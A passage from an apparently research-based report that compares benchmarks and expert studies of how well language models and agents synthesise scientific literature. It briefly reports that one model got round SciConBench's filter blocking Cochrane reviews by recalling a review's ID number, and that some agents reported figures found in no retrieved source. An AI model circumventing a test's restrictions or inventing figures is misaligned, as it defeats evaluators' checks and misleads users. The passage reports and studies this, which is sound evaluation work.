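One possible reference is a survey of experts, which asks a defined group of specialists whether they accept a claim and how sure they are. It measures agreement directly, and it can show that a loud minority is small or that a supposed fringe view has real support. But someone has to decide who counts as an expert, surveys go out of date, and no survey has covered most claims in a long report. Specialists may also agree because they have all read the same few papers.

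The alternative is to count the independent studies on each side. GraphEcho does this for its fictional claims, treating five separate studies against one as support and one against one as mixed. That works because Wang and colleagues made every study equally reliable. With real studies, a trial of ten thousand people may deserve more weight than five trials of fifty, so the count has to come with a quality rating. Independent studies can also share a flaw, such as the same faulty questionnaire.

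Independent sources are difficult to count. Zhongxuan Liu and colleagues point out that two sources can be independent for one claim but not for another. Two articles on school hours might take their figures for marks from the same database but run separate surveys of sleep, which makes them one source about marks and two about sleep. Liu and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the origins of claims from the text alone, because the same words could have come from one source or from two. Anyone counting sources therefore needs outside information, such as trial registration numbers, dataset names or news agency credits.

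With such a reference, a fair test could catch both errors. Suppose a survey finds that 70% of sleep researchers think later school starts raise marks, and people estimate that percentage after reading a report on the subject. If their average estimate is 95%, the report has manufactured consensus, and if it is 50%, the report has created false balance. A system couldn't improve its score on this test by hedging every sentence, though that would be the easiest way to do well on a measure that only penalizes missing dissent.

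## Whether models reach the conclusions of systematic reviews

Counting the independent studies on each side of a question works only if someone has found them all, merged the duplicate reports and judged how good each study is. Systematic reviewers do all of this. Medicine has thousands of systematic reviews, so researchers can check whether a model reaches the experts' conclusion when given the same question, or even the same studies. Models have performed anywhere from poorly to better than humans, and most of the variation comes from what the researchers asked them to do.

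### What a systematic review does

Reviewers start by writing down the question and the rules for which studies to include. In medicine, these usually name the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes. Fixing the rules early makes it harder to drop an inconvenient study later.

Systematic reviewers try to find every study that meets their criteria. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) describes four finished reviews. For one on physical activity, reviewers searched 15 databases and screened 4,868 records to find 50 that qualified. For another, on breast reconstruction, reviewers screened 6,308 records and kept 41 publications, which reported on 35 studies. Reviewers often search clinical trial registers too, because many trials never appear in a journal.

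The reviewers then rate each study's risk of bias, the chance that the way researchers ran it pushed the result in one direction. For example, a trial might lose track of many patients or let the people assessing the outcome know who received the drug. If the studies are similar enough, a meta-analysis combines their results into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise studies.

Finally, the reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as a whole, which is how far they trust it to show the true effect. Most use a system called GRADE, which has four levels:

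| Certainty | Meaning | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very likely close to the estimate | The drug reduces pain |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but could be substantially different | The drug probably reduces pain |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different | The drug may reduce pain |
| Very low | The true effect is likely to be substantially different | We are uncertain whether the drug reduces pain |

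Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies have a high risk of bias, contradict each other, give imprecise estimates or address a slightly different question, or if unfavourable results seem to have gone unpublished. The rating is separate from the size of the effect. Northfield and Eastbrook could report an enormous rise in marks, and the evidence would still be of very low certainty, because without comparison schools, reviewers couldn't tell what caused the rise.

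### When models get the same studies

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, tested 25 models without requiring them to search for studies. Their test, MedEvidence, has 284 questions, each based on a conclusion from one of 100 reviews by Cochrane, a non-profit organisation known for its systematic reviews of healthcare. A typical question asks whether fatigue is higher, lower or the same on a certain drug as on a placebo. For each question, the models received the studies behind the conclusion and chose one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data.

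DeepSeek V3 answered 62% of questions correctly, the most of any model, and GPT-4.1 answered 60%. Three clinicians who spent about ten minutes on each of 20 questions averaged 72%. With so few questions, the clinicians' margin of error is at least 11 percentage points, so their lead over the best model could be due to chance.

Accuracy rose with each step in the certainty of the evidence, from very low to high, and with agreement among the studies. DeepSeek V3 answered 92% of questions correctly when each study on its own supported the reviewers' answer, and 41% when none did. This gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Polzak and colleagues also used DeepSeek V3 to judge which answer each study supported. If it misread a study then, it would probably misread it again when answering the question.

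Longer inputs generally lowered accuracy, though less so for models with more than 100 billion parameters. The number of studies made no clear difference, and no model reached 60% accuracy even on questions with a single study. Several of the weakest models improved when given only abstracts instead of full articles, which suggests they had trouble processing the longer text. The best models usually did better with the full articles.

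One question the model got wrong was whether more patients survive to leave hospital when an untrained bystander gives continuous chest compressions than when the bystander pauses for rescue breaths. None of the three trials found a significant difference, so the model answered that there was none. The reviewers pooled the trials and found that survival was 21% more likely with continuous compressions (risk ratio 1.21, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46).

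Three inconclusive trials can add up to a significant result because their random errors partly cancel out. Imagine that all three were equally precise and each found a ratio of 1.21. Statisticians work with the logarithms of such ratios, and on that scale the pooled interval extends 0.184 on either side of the estimate. A single trial has a third of the data, so its interval would be √3 times as wide:

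0.184 × √3 = 0.319

Converted back to a ratio, the interval runs from 0.88 to 1.66. It includes 1, meaning no difference, so each trial alone would be inconclusive. The model counted the trials' individual conclusions instead of combining their numerical results.

Models also made the opposite error, accepting results that the reviewers doubted. Accuracy was lowest when the correct answer was "uncertain effect". One such question compared daily testing at school with ten days of isolation at home for pupils who had been in contact with someone with COVID-19. The only study found almost the same number of symptomatic infections under both policies, and DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference". But the confidence interval ran from 25% fewer infections to 22% more. Test results were also missing for staff at many of the schools, and the question covered all infections, including those without symptoms.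 The reviewers called the effect uncertain. None of the models answered correctly, although they had the full article.

Polzak and colleagues conclude that all the models lacked scientific scepticism. They also tried a prompt that told the models to note each study's design and population and grade its evidence. With this prompt, accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence, and DeepSeek V3's overall accuracy fell by nearly 20%. The prompt made the models summarise each study before answering, so they may have lost details they needed.

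The criticism that the models lack scepticism seems right for the COVID-19 question, but the test probably overstates the problem in general. First, the models saw only the abstract for 215 of the 329 studies, and the researchers checked that the texts contained the numbers behind each conclusion, but not whether they mentioned the weaknesses the reviewers had objected to. Second, the answer key is hard to predict. If the reviewers wrote that a drug "may reduce" pain, the usual wording for low certainty, the correct answer is "lower", and a cautious model that answers "uncertain effect" gets no credit. All 25 models are also old, so the scores are weak evidence of how the best current models would do.

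### When agents have to search

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) sets a task much closer to what a deep research agent does. An agent gets only a question, searches the open web, and writes a paragraph. The test, SciConBench, had 9,214 questions by October 2026, each from a Cochrane review and paired with the reviewers' written conclusions.

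The agent could find the Cochrane review and copy it, so the researchers filter everything it retrieves. They remove Cochrane's own pages, search results with "Cochrane" or the review's name in the title, results published after the review, and any opened page that contains the word "Cochrane". One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, got around the filter by recalling a review's identification number and requesting the article from a database, so the researchers blocked that too.

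A language model then splits both texts into single facts and compares them. Precision measures how well the review backs up the agent's facts:

precision = share of facts the review supports × (1 − share it contradicts)

Recall is the share of the facts in the reviewers' conclusions that the agent's paragraph covers. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, if an agent writes ten facts, of which the review supports five, contradicts one and doesn't mention four, its precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the agent's paragraph covers three of the reviewers' ten facts, recall is 0.30, and F1 is 2 × 0.45 × 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.36. F1 is low if a system writes only one safe sentence, which lowers recall, or writes everything it can think of, which lowers precision.

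The main experiment used 268 reviews published after January 2025, when the training data of the most recent model ended. These are some of the F1 scores:

| System | No search | Search with answers blocked | Search with answers available |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-deep-research | not tested | 0.337 | 0.508 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.300 | 0.344 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.297 | 0.382 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.194 | 0.213 |

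The best score with the answers blocked was 0.337. Three models were also tested without search, and searching under these conditions did not really improve their scores over answering from memory. One possible reason is that many Cochrane reviews are updates, so the models may have learned an earlier edition in training.

Only one newer model does much better. SciConBench has a public dashboard that tracks new models on a fixed set of reviews and on newly published ones. In the September 2026 release, with answers blocked, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411. The other six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.312, scored between 0.299 and 0.324. These scores come from a different sample of 185 reviews, so the comparison with 0.337 is only approximate.

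Precision counts a fact as unsupported if the review's abstract and plain-language summary don't mention it, even if it is true, so an F1 of 0.411 doesn't mean that 59% of what the model wrote was wrong. With answers blocked, o3-deep-research wrote about 30 facts per question, while the reviewers' conclusions contained about ten. The reviews supported 45% of the agent's facts, didn't address 49%, and contradicted 6%. Still, 73% of the agent's paragraphs contained at least one contradicted fact.

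Low recall is harder to excuse. o3-deep-research covered about a third of the reviewers' facts and GPT-6.1 Sol a little under half, although both wrote their paragraphs for this purpose. Jung and colleagues found that agents often merged separate findings into one general statement. Of the 20 logs they read closely, 18 contained errors in how the agent drew its conclusions, and six contained errors in how it searched or chose sources. Some agents reported precise figures that weren't in any page they had retrieved.

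They also found that agents misjudged certainty, as in MedEvidence. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" showed that the DASH diet, which limits salt and saturated fat, prevents heart disease, but the Cochrane review rates the certainty of that evidence as low to very low. Another of their examples is less convincing. They say o3-deep-research got the direction of an effect wrong when it wrote that early open surgery for bleeding in the brain had not significantly improved survival in large trials. The review concludes that surgery to remove the clot may reduce deaths, but it covers more kinds of surgery, so both statements could be true.

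The scores from tests in which the tools could look up the Cochrane reviews may matter more to users, because ordinary searches don't block Cochrane. OpenEvidence, a search tool for doctors, scored 0.522, and Google's AI Overview scored 0.384. About half of OpenEvidence's answers contained at least one fact that the review contradicted. The scores from tests with the reviews blocked indicate what to expect on the many questions that no systematic review has covered.

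### Where automation does as well as experts

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) reports much better results for otto-SR, a system that uses language models to carry out the steps of a review. In screening, it kept 96.7% of the eligible studies, compared with 81.7% for pairs of people, and it rejected ineligible ones about as reliably as they did. When it copied data from the studies, 93.1% of its entries were correct, compared with 79.7% for people. It then reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, which Cao's team estimates would take people about 12 years.

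A conference version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that these tests covered 32,357 records for screening and 4,495 items of data. It describes the people in the comparison as graduate-level researchers, who may be less accurate than experienced reviewers.

Otto-SR found 114 eligible studies for the 12 reviews, which had originally included 64. According to the revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, the new studies made a result statistically significant in two reviews and removed significance in one. Two people had checked the system's output before these calculations, so the changed results aren't the system's work alone. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the developers hadn't released the system as of 2026, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test.

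Models also did well at assessing single papers. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, Kokkas, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts and four models fill in a detailed form for 24 papers. The papers investigate whether a virus similar to one that causes breast cancer in mice contributes to the disease in humans. GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Two Gemini models were more lenient about what counts as evidence that a microbe causes cancer.

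This is a good result, but matching the experts is easier when they disagree a lot with each other. The models were also weakest at judging a study's methods and noticing contradictions within a paper, the skills that MedEvidence and SciConBench depend on most.

Sousa-Pinto, Bognanni and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Platforms to Support Searches in Evidence Synthesis Studies*, had already reviewed 32 trials of mometasone, a nasal spray for hay fever. In November 2024, they tested how many of these trials they could find with three AI search tools, partly by following the references in earlier reviews that the tools turned up. They found 18 of the 32 (56%) and none of the nine unpublished trials. Yet the pooled results were much the same. For nasal symptoms in seasonal hay fever, the spray lowered the symptom score by 0.98 points in the trials they found and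 by 0.95 in the full review, though the margin of error was wider with fewer trials.

A pooled average can stay much the same when many studies are missing, if the missing studies resemble the rest. Here they may have differed somewhat, because the spray looked more effective in the smaller set of trials on all four outcomes. That could be chance, but it is also what one would expect if trials with weaker results are less likely to be published in a journal. The smaller set also received a higher certainty rating for seasonal nasal symptoms, "high" instead of "moderate", because the full set of trials was less consistent. The incomplete search therefore hardly changed the estimate but made the evidence look more certain than it was.

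Lau and Golder tested one of the same tools, Elicit, in early 2025. It found and kept 39.5% of the eligible studies on average, compared with 94.5% for the original searches. It also found 11 eligible studies that the original reviewers had missed, several of them in journals outside the main medical databases. Elicit was therefore a poor replacement for the usual search but useful as an addition to it.

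### Why the results differ so much

The five tests have less in common than their conclusions suggest:

| Test | What the system received | What it had to produce | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polzak and colleagues | The studies behind one conclusion | One of five answers | 62% correct at best |
| Jung and colleagues | A question, and web search with the answer blocked | A paragraph of conclusions | F1 of 0.411 at best |
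| Cao | Records and studies to process for a review | Decisions on eligibility, and data | 97% of eligible studies kept, 93% of data correct |
| Kokkas and colleagues | One paper at a time and a form | Answers on the form | Two models on a par with experts |
| Sousa-Pinto and colleagues | A question | A list of trials | 56% of trials, similar pooled result |

The better results from otto-SR probably come from giving models more narrowly defined tasks, not from using more capable models. According to UBC Wiki, otto-SR uses models such as GPT-4.1, which got only 60% on MedEvidence. Screening a record or copying a number involves one document and a written rule. People have already decided what to look for, and a statistical formula pools the results. In MedEvidence and SciConBench, the model has to combine the studies itself and decide how far to trust them, usually without a procedure to follow.

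This suggests that a system could reach much better conclusions if it worked through the reviewers' steps one at a time, filling in a form for each study's risk of bias and running a program for the meta-analysis. For randomised trials, otto-SR's ratings of bias agreed almost perfectly with the comparison ratings (0.98 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement), although such figures can be high simply because most trials get the same rating. None of these five tests checked whether good ratings lead to well-worded conclusions.

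The scoring also differs. The pooled result for mometasone is an average, which can stay about the same even when many trials are missed. SciConBench checks every fact, so each omission lowers the score. An agent could therefore get the main effect right and still score below 0.5.

*Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the joint policy of four organisations that publish systematic reviews: Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Reviewers may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the quality of the review. They must supervise it, disclose any use in which it makes or suggests judgements, and take responsibility for the result. Cochrane was still teaching this approach in October 2026, in a webinar called *A framework for selecting and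 using AI tools*.

Rapid reviews are faster and less thorough than systematic reviews. In *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, Cochrane's group for rapid reviews tells reviewers not to automate any step fully, but encourages them to use AI as a second checker (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites evidence that a person screening abstracts alone misses about 13% of relevant studies, and that up to half of the data items people extract contain errors. For AI tools, the median error rate in extraction was 14%.

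These figures support using AI as a second checker, because a person and a model will often miss different things. The ban on full automation is harder to justify for screening, where otto-SR missed fewer studies than people did. The group argues, among other things, that full automation violates Cochrane's existing standards, but that doesn't show the standards are right. The case for human control is much stronger for final judgements about certainty, where the models in MedEvidence and SciConBench did worst.

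### Whether an expert review is the right standard

The experts' conclusion, which these comparisons treat as correct, is sometimes wrong. Reviewers miss studies, such as the 11 that Elicit found. Reviews also go out of date, so Cochrane aims to revisit the literature every two years. Most conclusions stay the same, but when otto-SR updated 12 reviews with newer and overlooked studies, the statistical significance of a result changed in three of them. A model that disagreed with one of those three original reviews might have been right.

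The two benchmarks mostly avoid the problem of outdated reviews. MedEvidence gives the models the same studies that the reviewers used, and SciConBench removes search results published after the review. But experts still disagree on both benchmarks. The three clinicians who took the MedEvidence test agreed only moderately, though for each question at least one of them was right. In SciConBench, two doctors who judged whether a review supported particular facts gave the same answer 69% of the time.

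Nobody knows what a second team of experts would score on SciConBench. Jung and colleagues submitted the reviewers' own conclusions as if a model had written them, and these scored 0.95. This shows that correct answers score highly, but an independent team would choose different details and wording. Its score would be lower, perhaps much lower, and without it we can't tell how far 0.411 is from expert work. The researchers explain that such a baseline is hard to get because a Cochrane review can take more than two years.

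Despite these faults, a systematic review is a better standard than an expert's opinion, because its authors publish their search, ratings and reasons. When a model disagrees with a review, readers can check whether the model found a newer trial, overlooked a flaw or misread a number. If a study only counts matches, all three are scored as the same error.

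## What experts find when they read a model's review

Counting matched facts can't show whether a synthesis would be useful to someone who knows the field. Having experts read it is a more direct test, and two 2026 studies that did this had contrasting main findings. In a study published in *Nature* in February, scientists often preferred answers from a system called OpenScholar to answers written by other experts. In November, a study of the literature on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern, found that models' syntheses were largely accurate but offered little insight.

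Both findings can be right. In the first study, experts took about five minutes to choose between two short answers. In the second, two reviewers, one of whom had recently published a review of the same literature, scored long syntheses theme by theme.

### How OpenScholar writes an answer

*OpenScholar* (2024), a preprint of the *Nature* article by Asai, He and colleagues, describes how the OpenScholar system selects passages before its language model writes anything. The system draws on 45 million open-access papers, cut into passages of 250 words. For each question, one program picks the 100 passages closest to it in meaning, while a keyword search and a web search add more papers. A second program ranks the passages by reading each one together with the question. It keeps at most three passages from any one paper and gives extra weight to papers that are often cited. This weighting probably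 helps the system find standard works, but it also makes a little-cited dissenting paper less likely to reach the model.

The language model receives the top ten passages and writes a draft. It then writes up to three comments on the draft, for example that the answer covers results from only one type of task. If a comment identifies missing material, the system searches again, and the model revises the draft for each comment in turn. Finally, it finds statements that lack a needed citation and adds one from the retrieved passages.

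Asai and colleagues tested what each step contributes by removing it. Without the ranking step, the version that uses GPT-4o fell from 57.7 to 52.4 for correctness on computer science questions, and from 39.5 to 22.9 for citations. Removing the self-criticism step lowered its scores less, to 55.1 and 31.0. A second version uses a much smaller model that the team trained for the task. Removing self-criticism hardly changed its correctness and slightly raised its citation score, so self-criticism may help only when the model is capable enough to act on it.

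### Why experts preferred its answers

Twelve PhD students and postdoctoral researchers wrote answers to 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine. They could use ordinary search engines but no language models, and spent just under an hour on each answer. Sixteen experts, including these twelve, then compared the human answers with answers from three systems, though nobody judged answers to their own questions. The last three columns show how far each system scored above or below the human answers on a five-point scale.

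| System | System preferred | Tie | Human preferred | Average length | Coverage | Organisation | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 32% | 14% | 54% | 281 words | −0.2 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| OpenScholar, small model | 51% | 12% | 37% | 579 words | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70% | 7% | 23% | 716 words | +0.9 | +0.8 | 0.0 |

The model's answers had a clear lead in the results that the University of Washington reported in its announcement, with 51% to the human answers' 37% and the rest ties.

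Coverage seems to be the main reason evaluators preferred some of the models' answers to the experts'. The small model's answers were less organised and less relevant than the experts' but covered more, and evaluators preferred them. GPT-4o without search wrote better-organised answers that covered less, and evaluators preferred the experts' answers. But the preferred model answers were also longer. The experts' answers averaged 290 words. The two versions of OpenScholar wrote 2.0 and 2.5 times as much, while GPT-4o without search wrote about the same amount as the experts.

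To test whether experts preferred OpenScholar's answers only for their length, Asai and colleagues used GPT-4o to shorten 50 of them to an average of 333 words. Experts preferred the shortened answer or called a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full-length answers. Length alone therefore probably doesn't explain the preference, since a short answer condensed from ten well-chosen passages can still cover a lot. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the margin of error with 50 questions is about 12 percentage points. The 75% also combines wins and ties, so shortening could have turned some wins into ties without changing the total.

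The experts' explanations fit this account only loosely. Of 59 sampled explanations, 29% mentioned coverage, 23% relevance, 12% organisation and 9% citations, so coverage led relevance by only three or four explanations. One expert preferred an answer whose opening relied heavily on a single paper, because the other answer was "too short and concise".

None of these categories covers correctness, and the experts had little time to check it. They spent about five minutes on each comparison, and just reading a human answer and one from the GPT-4o version takes over four at a typical speed. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have judged the overall quality of the writing more than the facts or citations. Quick impressions can be misleading. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), researchers had Claude choose the most relevant papers and write a 1,500-word review of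 them. Claude seemed competent at first but struggled to tell stronger studies from weaker ones.

The University of Washington also says that OpenScholar cited sources as accurately as human experts. On an automatic check scored out of 100, the small model got 42.8 and the experts got 42.9. The GPT-4o version, which experts liked best, got 37.5. Such low scores for careful human writers suggest that the check was too strict, and Asai and colleagues note that it can fail a sentence whose source appears in the next one.

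OpenScholar therefore did better than an expert's hour of work, but this doesn't show that it would do better than a published review. The result is still impressive, because the GPT-4o version took about a minute and a half per answer. Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026) reports that the researchers themselves don't think such systems can fully automate the work. The agent DR Tulu continues the project, according to *Now in Nature* (2026), a statement from Ai2, which helped build OpenScholar. DR Tulu still smoothed many of its conclusions in Singha Roy and colleagues' test.

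### When the human drafts cover more

A larger comparison gave the opposite result. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 105 researchers compare drafts of literature reviews, mostly on AI topics, without knowing who or what had written them. Each researcher judged topics in their own area. The researchers chose a winner in 904 comparisons between a system and a human, and they chose the system in 208 of them (23%).

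Zhao and colleagues also turned the results into ratings like those of chess players. If they use the usual scale, a system rated d points below a human should win this share of comparisons:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

The table shows the results of this formula for GPT-5.2, the highest-rated of the nine main systems, and for Open Deep Research, a program that guides a language model through the steps of a review. The ratings for Open Deep Research come from fewer topics.

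| What the researchers compared | GPT-5.2 | Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 29% | 32% |
| Support for claims | 46% | 30% |
| Structure | 26% | 48% |
| Research suggestions | 19% | 41% |
| Overall usefulness | 22% | 39% |

GPT-5.2 nearly matched the human drafts on support for its claims but did worst at suggesting important, non-obvious research. Its drafts seem accurate but not insightful. Open Deep Research has almost the reverse profile, and it nearly matched the human drafts on structure, meaning how well a draft shows the relationships between approaches. So not all systems share GPT-5.2's weakness, and the procedure around a model may matter as much as the model.

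The human drafts had the best rating for coverage, whereas the human answers in the OpenScholar study lost on coverage. This may be the main reason the two results differ, since an hour's work is easier to beat on coverage than a more thorough draft. But Zhao and colleagues don't explain who wrote the human drafts or how long they took, so nobody can check this directly.

The researchers agreed 86% of the time on which draft they would rather start from, but only 56% of the time on which had better research suggestions. This makes the ratings for suggestions less trustworthy than the overall ratings.

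### What the tools could find

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) followed the writing of a review step by step. The Spanish plume is a layer of warm, dry air that moves over western Europe above a layer of moist air. It stops the moist air from rising, and severe thunderstorms can follow if the moist air breaks through.

David Schultz, one of the researchers, had already led a published review of the subject. He and his co-authors found 102 articles containing the phrase "Spanish plume" and judged that 18 discussed it in substance and 84 only mentioned it. This makes the topic a good test, because the researchers could count what each tool missed.

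They first asked five tools to find articles containing the phrase. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found 42 of the 102 articles, ChatGPT's deep research mode 40, Gemini's 16, Claude Code 15, and Claude's research mode 7. Together the tools found 57. Gemini's output gave a count of 35 articles that had passed its screening but named only 16 of them.

The researchers then cleared the browser and ran Codex and Claude Code with the same prompt before and after logging in to a university library. Codex's count rose from 42 articles to 82, and Claude Code's from 15 to 79. Most of the gain came from one publisher, Wiley, where each found 53 of 62 articles after login.

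Blocked requests, as well as missing subscriptions, kept the agents from finding articles. Without the login, Claude Code found none of the American Meteorological Society's 11 articles because the society's website blocked the agent's automated requests, although the articles are free to read a year after publication. Codex got in and found eight. The login also got both agents past sites that had blocked them, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from the subscriptions.

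Other articles were hard to find because of how databases store them. A search for the phrase returned 183 results in Google Scholar, which covers full texts, and 11 in Web of Science, which covers only titles, abstracts and keywords. Many older articles in the journal *Weather* are online only as scanned images, so text searches can't find the phrase in them.

In one respect, these totals make the searches look worse than they were, because missing an article that mentions the plume once does little harm. The 18 substantial articles matter more, and each of the five tools found between 4 and 12 of them. Together, the tools found 78% of the articles from 2020 onward but 48% of those from 1995 to 2019, so a review based on these searches would lean toward recent work.

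### Exact quotations and inflated importance

Al Kalbani and colleagues tested reading separately from searching by giving all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads. Each tool filled in a table with one row per article, including how the article used the term and a supporting quotation.

The quotations were mostly exact. All 100 from Codex and all 101 from Claude appeared word for word in the right article. NotebookLM changed the wording of 7 of its 101 and gave the wrong page for more than half of the rest.

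All three tools recognised the 18 substantial articles, but of the 84 passing mentions, Codex also classed 66 (79%) as substantial, NotebookLM 65 (77%) and Claude 34 (40%). Codex therefore counted 84 substantial articles instead of 18. Borderline cases alone can't explain an overcount this large, although the line between a mention and a discussion is partly a matter of judgement and the researchers counted every departure from the published review as an error.

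The error is hard to see in a finished text because each quotation is real. It could make a subject look much better studied than it is and help create the false consensus that comes from counting copies as separate sources.

### Accurate syntheses with little insight

The same three tools then wrote syntheses of the 102 articles on ten themes, such as where the air comes from and what the literature agrees on. Two of the study's co-authors, Schultz and Alexandra Anderson-Frey, scored them without knowing which tool had written which. Anderson-Frey studies severe storms but had no part in the earlier review. They rated each theme from 1 to 5 on writing, depth, veracity, insight and usefulness. The averages in the table cover all five criteria.

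| Tool | Schultz: veracity | Schultz: insight | Schultz: average | Anderson-Frey: veracity | Anderson-Frey: insight | Anderson-Frey: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.68 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.78 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.34 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.92 |
| Claude Code | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.32 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.82 |

Both reviewers rated veracity above insight for every tool, but the gap varied a lot. Anderson-Frey's gap was 1.1 to 1.4 points, while Schultz's was 0.8 for NotebookLM, 0.5 for Codex and only 0.1 for Claude. Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that the tools "did not synthesize the literature effectively". That is too sweeping, because the published review's lead author gave one of them 4.2 for insight.

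The reviewers disagreed most sharply about Claude, which averaged 4.32 from Schultz and 2.82 from Anderson-Frey. Schultz's ratings were 0.94 points higher on average, but even after subtracting that difference, he rated Claude more than half a point higher than she did and Codex half a point lower. The two gave the same score in 24% of all 150 pairs of ratings, compared with the 20% expected if both had chosen scores at random.

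Claude's synthesis was 7,480 words, about twice as long as the others. It cited 79 of the 102 articles, compared with 41 for NotebookLM and 27 for Codex. Only Claude's cited all 18 substantial articles, but it also cited most of the rest. Schultz rated it highly for depth and usefulness, so he may have valued coverage as the OpenScholar experts did, though he also wrote that its length gave it "more opportunities to get it wrong". Anderson-Frey gave no credit for the extra length. She described one of Codex's answers as "plausible-sounding discussion that kind of circles around a whole lot of nothing".

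The worst overstatement came in the theme on areas of agreement. NotebookLM's output described "absolute consensus", although the prompt said not to describe anything as consensus unless the sources demonstrated it. Schultz noticed that all three tools wrote with unusual confidence on this theme and wondered whether they recognise degrees of certainty at all. The question may have contributed to this confidence, since asking for areas of agreement implies that there are some.

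Another error would pass any citation check, because several articles make it too. One synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer, but in the original definition from 1968, it is the warm, *dry* air above the moist layer. The difference matters for understanding the storms because the dry layer is the lid. A reader who thinks the plume is moist would probably predict a storm when it arrives over dry air, even though there would be little moisture to feed one.

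Some mistakes were easier to catch. Both quotations in NotebookLM's synthesis had faults. It credited one to an article, but the sentence came from a referee's comment on the manuscript. None of the tools mentioned that Spain lies on the path of air from Africa, which is central to the debate about where the plume originates.

The syntheses also contained some good ideas. In its list of research gaps, Claude pointed out that some articles use "plume" for the dry air and others for the moist air beneath it, which is the confusion behind the error above. Claude and Codex both proposed research similar to what the published review recommended, such as tracing the air's path across many events.

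### Whether the prompt held the tools back

Al Kalbani and colleagues partly blame their own prompt for the lack of insight. It required the tools to cite a source and page for every claim, use no outside knowledge and write "not established" where evidence was missing. These rules discouraged unsupported statements without encouraging justified interpretation. The tools also had to label each statement, and only one of the three labels, "cross-article synthesis inference", allowed them to reason across articles, but the prompt didn't define it. A tool could stay safely within the rules by reporting only what was in each article.

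This explanation is plausible, and it fits Singha Roy and colleagues' rewriting experiment, in which similar instructions turned one of Luna's recommendations into a list of options.

But the prompt can't be the whole explanation. It called for a critical synthesis rather than a summary of each article, and its themes included disagreements and research gaps. Claude worked under the same rules, and Schultz still rated its insight highly. Excessive caution can make a text dull, but it can't explain the overconfident claim of "absolute consensus", which the rules didn't prevent.

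Al Kalbani and colleagues tested only one prompt. Researchers could separate the two explanations fairly easily by running the same tools on the same articles with a second prompt that asks for interpretations and the reasons for them. If the ratings for insight rose while those for veracity held steady, the original prompt was the main problem. If the ratings for veracity fell, the cautious output was justified.

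### What a test of insight would have to ask

When reviewers rate "insight" from 1 to 5, each has to decide what counts as insight. A better test would require a conclusion that follows from several articles together, that none of them states, and that experts can recognise when they read it.

In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025), twelve specialists wrote 67 questions about high-temperature superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. In one question, they asked for the evidence that these materials have a quantum critical point, a transition between two states of matter at absolute zero. They listed ten kinds of evidence that a full answer should include.

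Even the best answers mentioned only a few of the ten. Two of the systems had a library of 1,726 experimental papers that included the relevant ones, but some of those never use the phrase "quantum critical point". The systems matched words, so they could miss experiments that the specialists knew were relevant. Seeing how an experiment bears on a question is close to what Kvanvig means by understanding.

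The systems date from late 2024, so their failure is weak evidence about current ones, but a list of expected connections is a much clearer standard than a general rating. Guo and colleagues also found that NotebookLM, using the library, gave more balanced and better-supported answers than four systems that searched the web. This is consistent with the Spanish plume study on the value of access. Their specialists complained of speculation presented authoritatively as consensus.

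For the Spanish plume, such a list might include that authors use the name for different things and that Spain lies on the path from Africa. Experts should write the list before seeing any of the models' answers. The prompt shouldn't reveal the answers, as it partly did here, because four of the ten themes came from problems the published review had identified. The scoring should also subtract points for connections the evidence doesn't support, or a tool could do well by guessing. Ideally, the expert review used for comparison would still be unpublished. Schultz's had been out for more than a year, so it may have been in the models' training data.

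More reviewers and topics would help too. Veracity scored higher than insight in all six combinations of reviewer and tool, but there were only two reviewers. If each of them tends to mark insight lower than veracity whatever they read, there are really two comparisons, and the chance of both favoring veracity is 1 in 4. It would be 1 in 64 for six independent comparisons, each equally likely to go either way. Each tool also wrote only one synthesis, so the differences between tools could be luck. The topic is also unusual, because the researchers chose it partly for its confusing central term.

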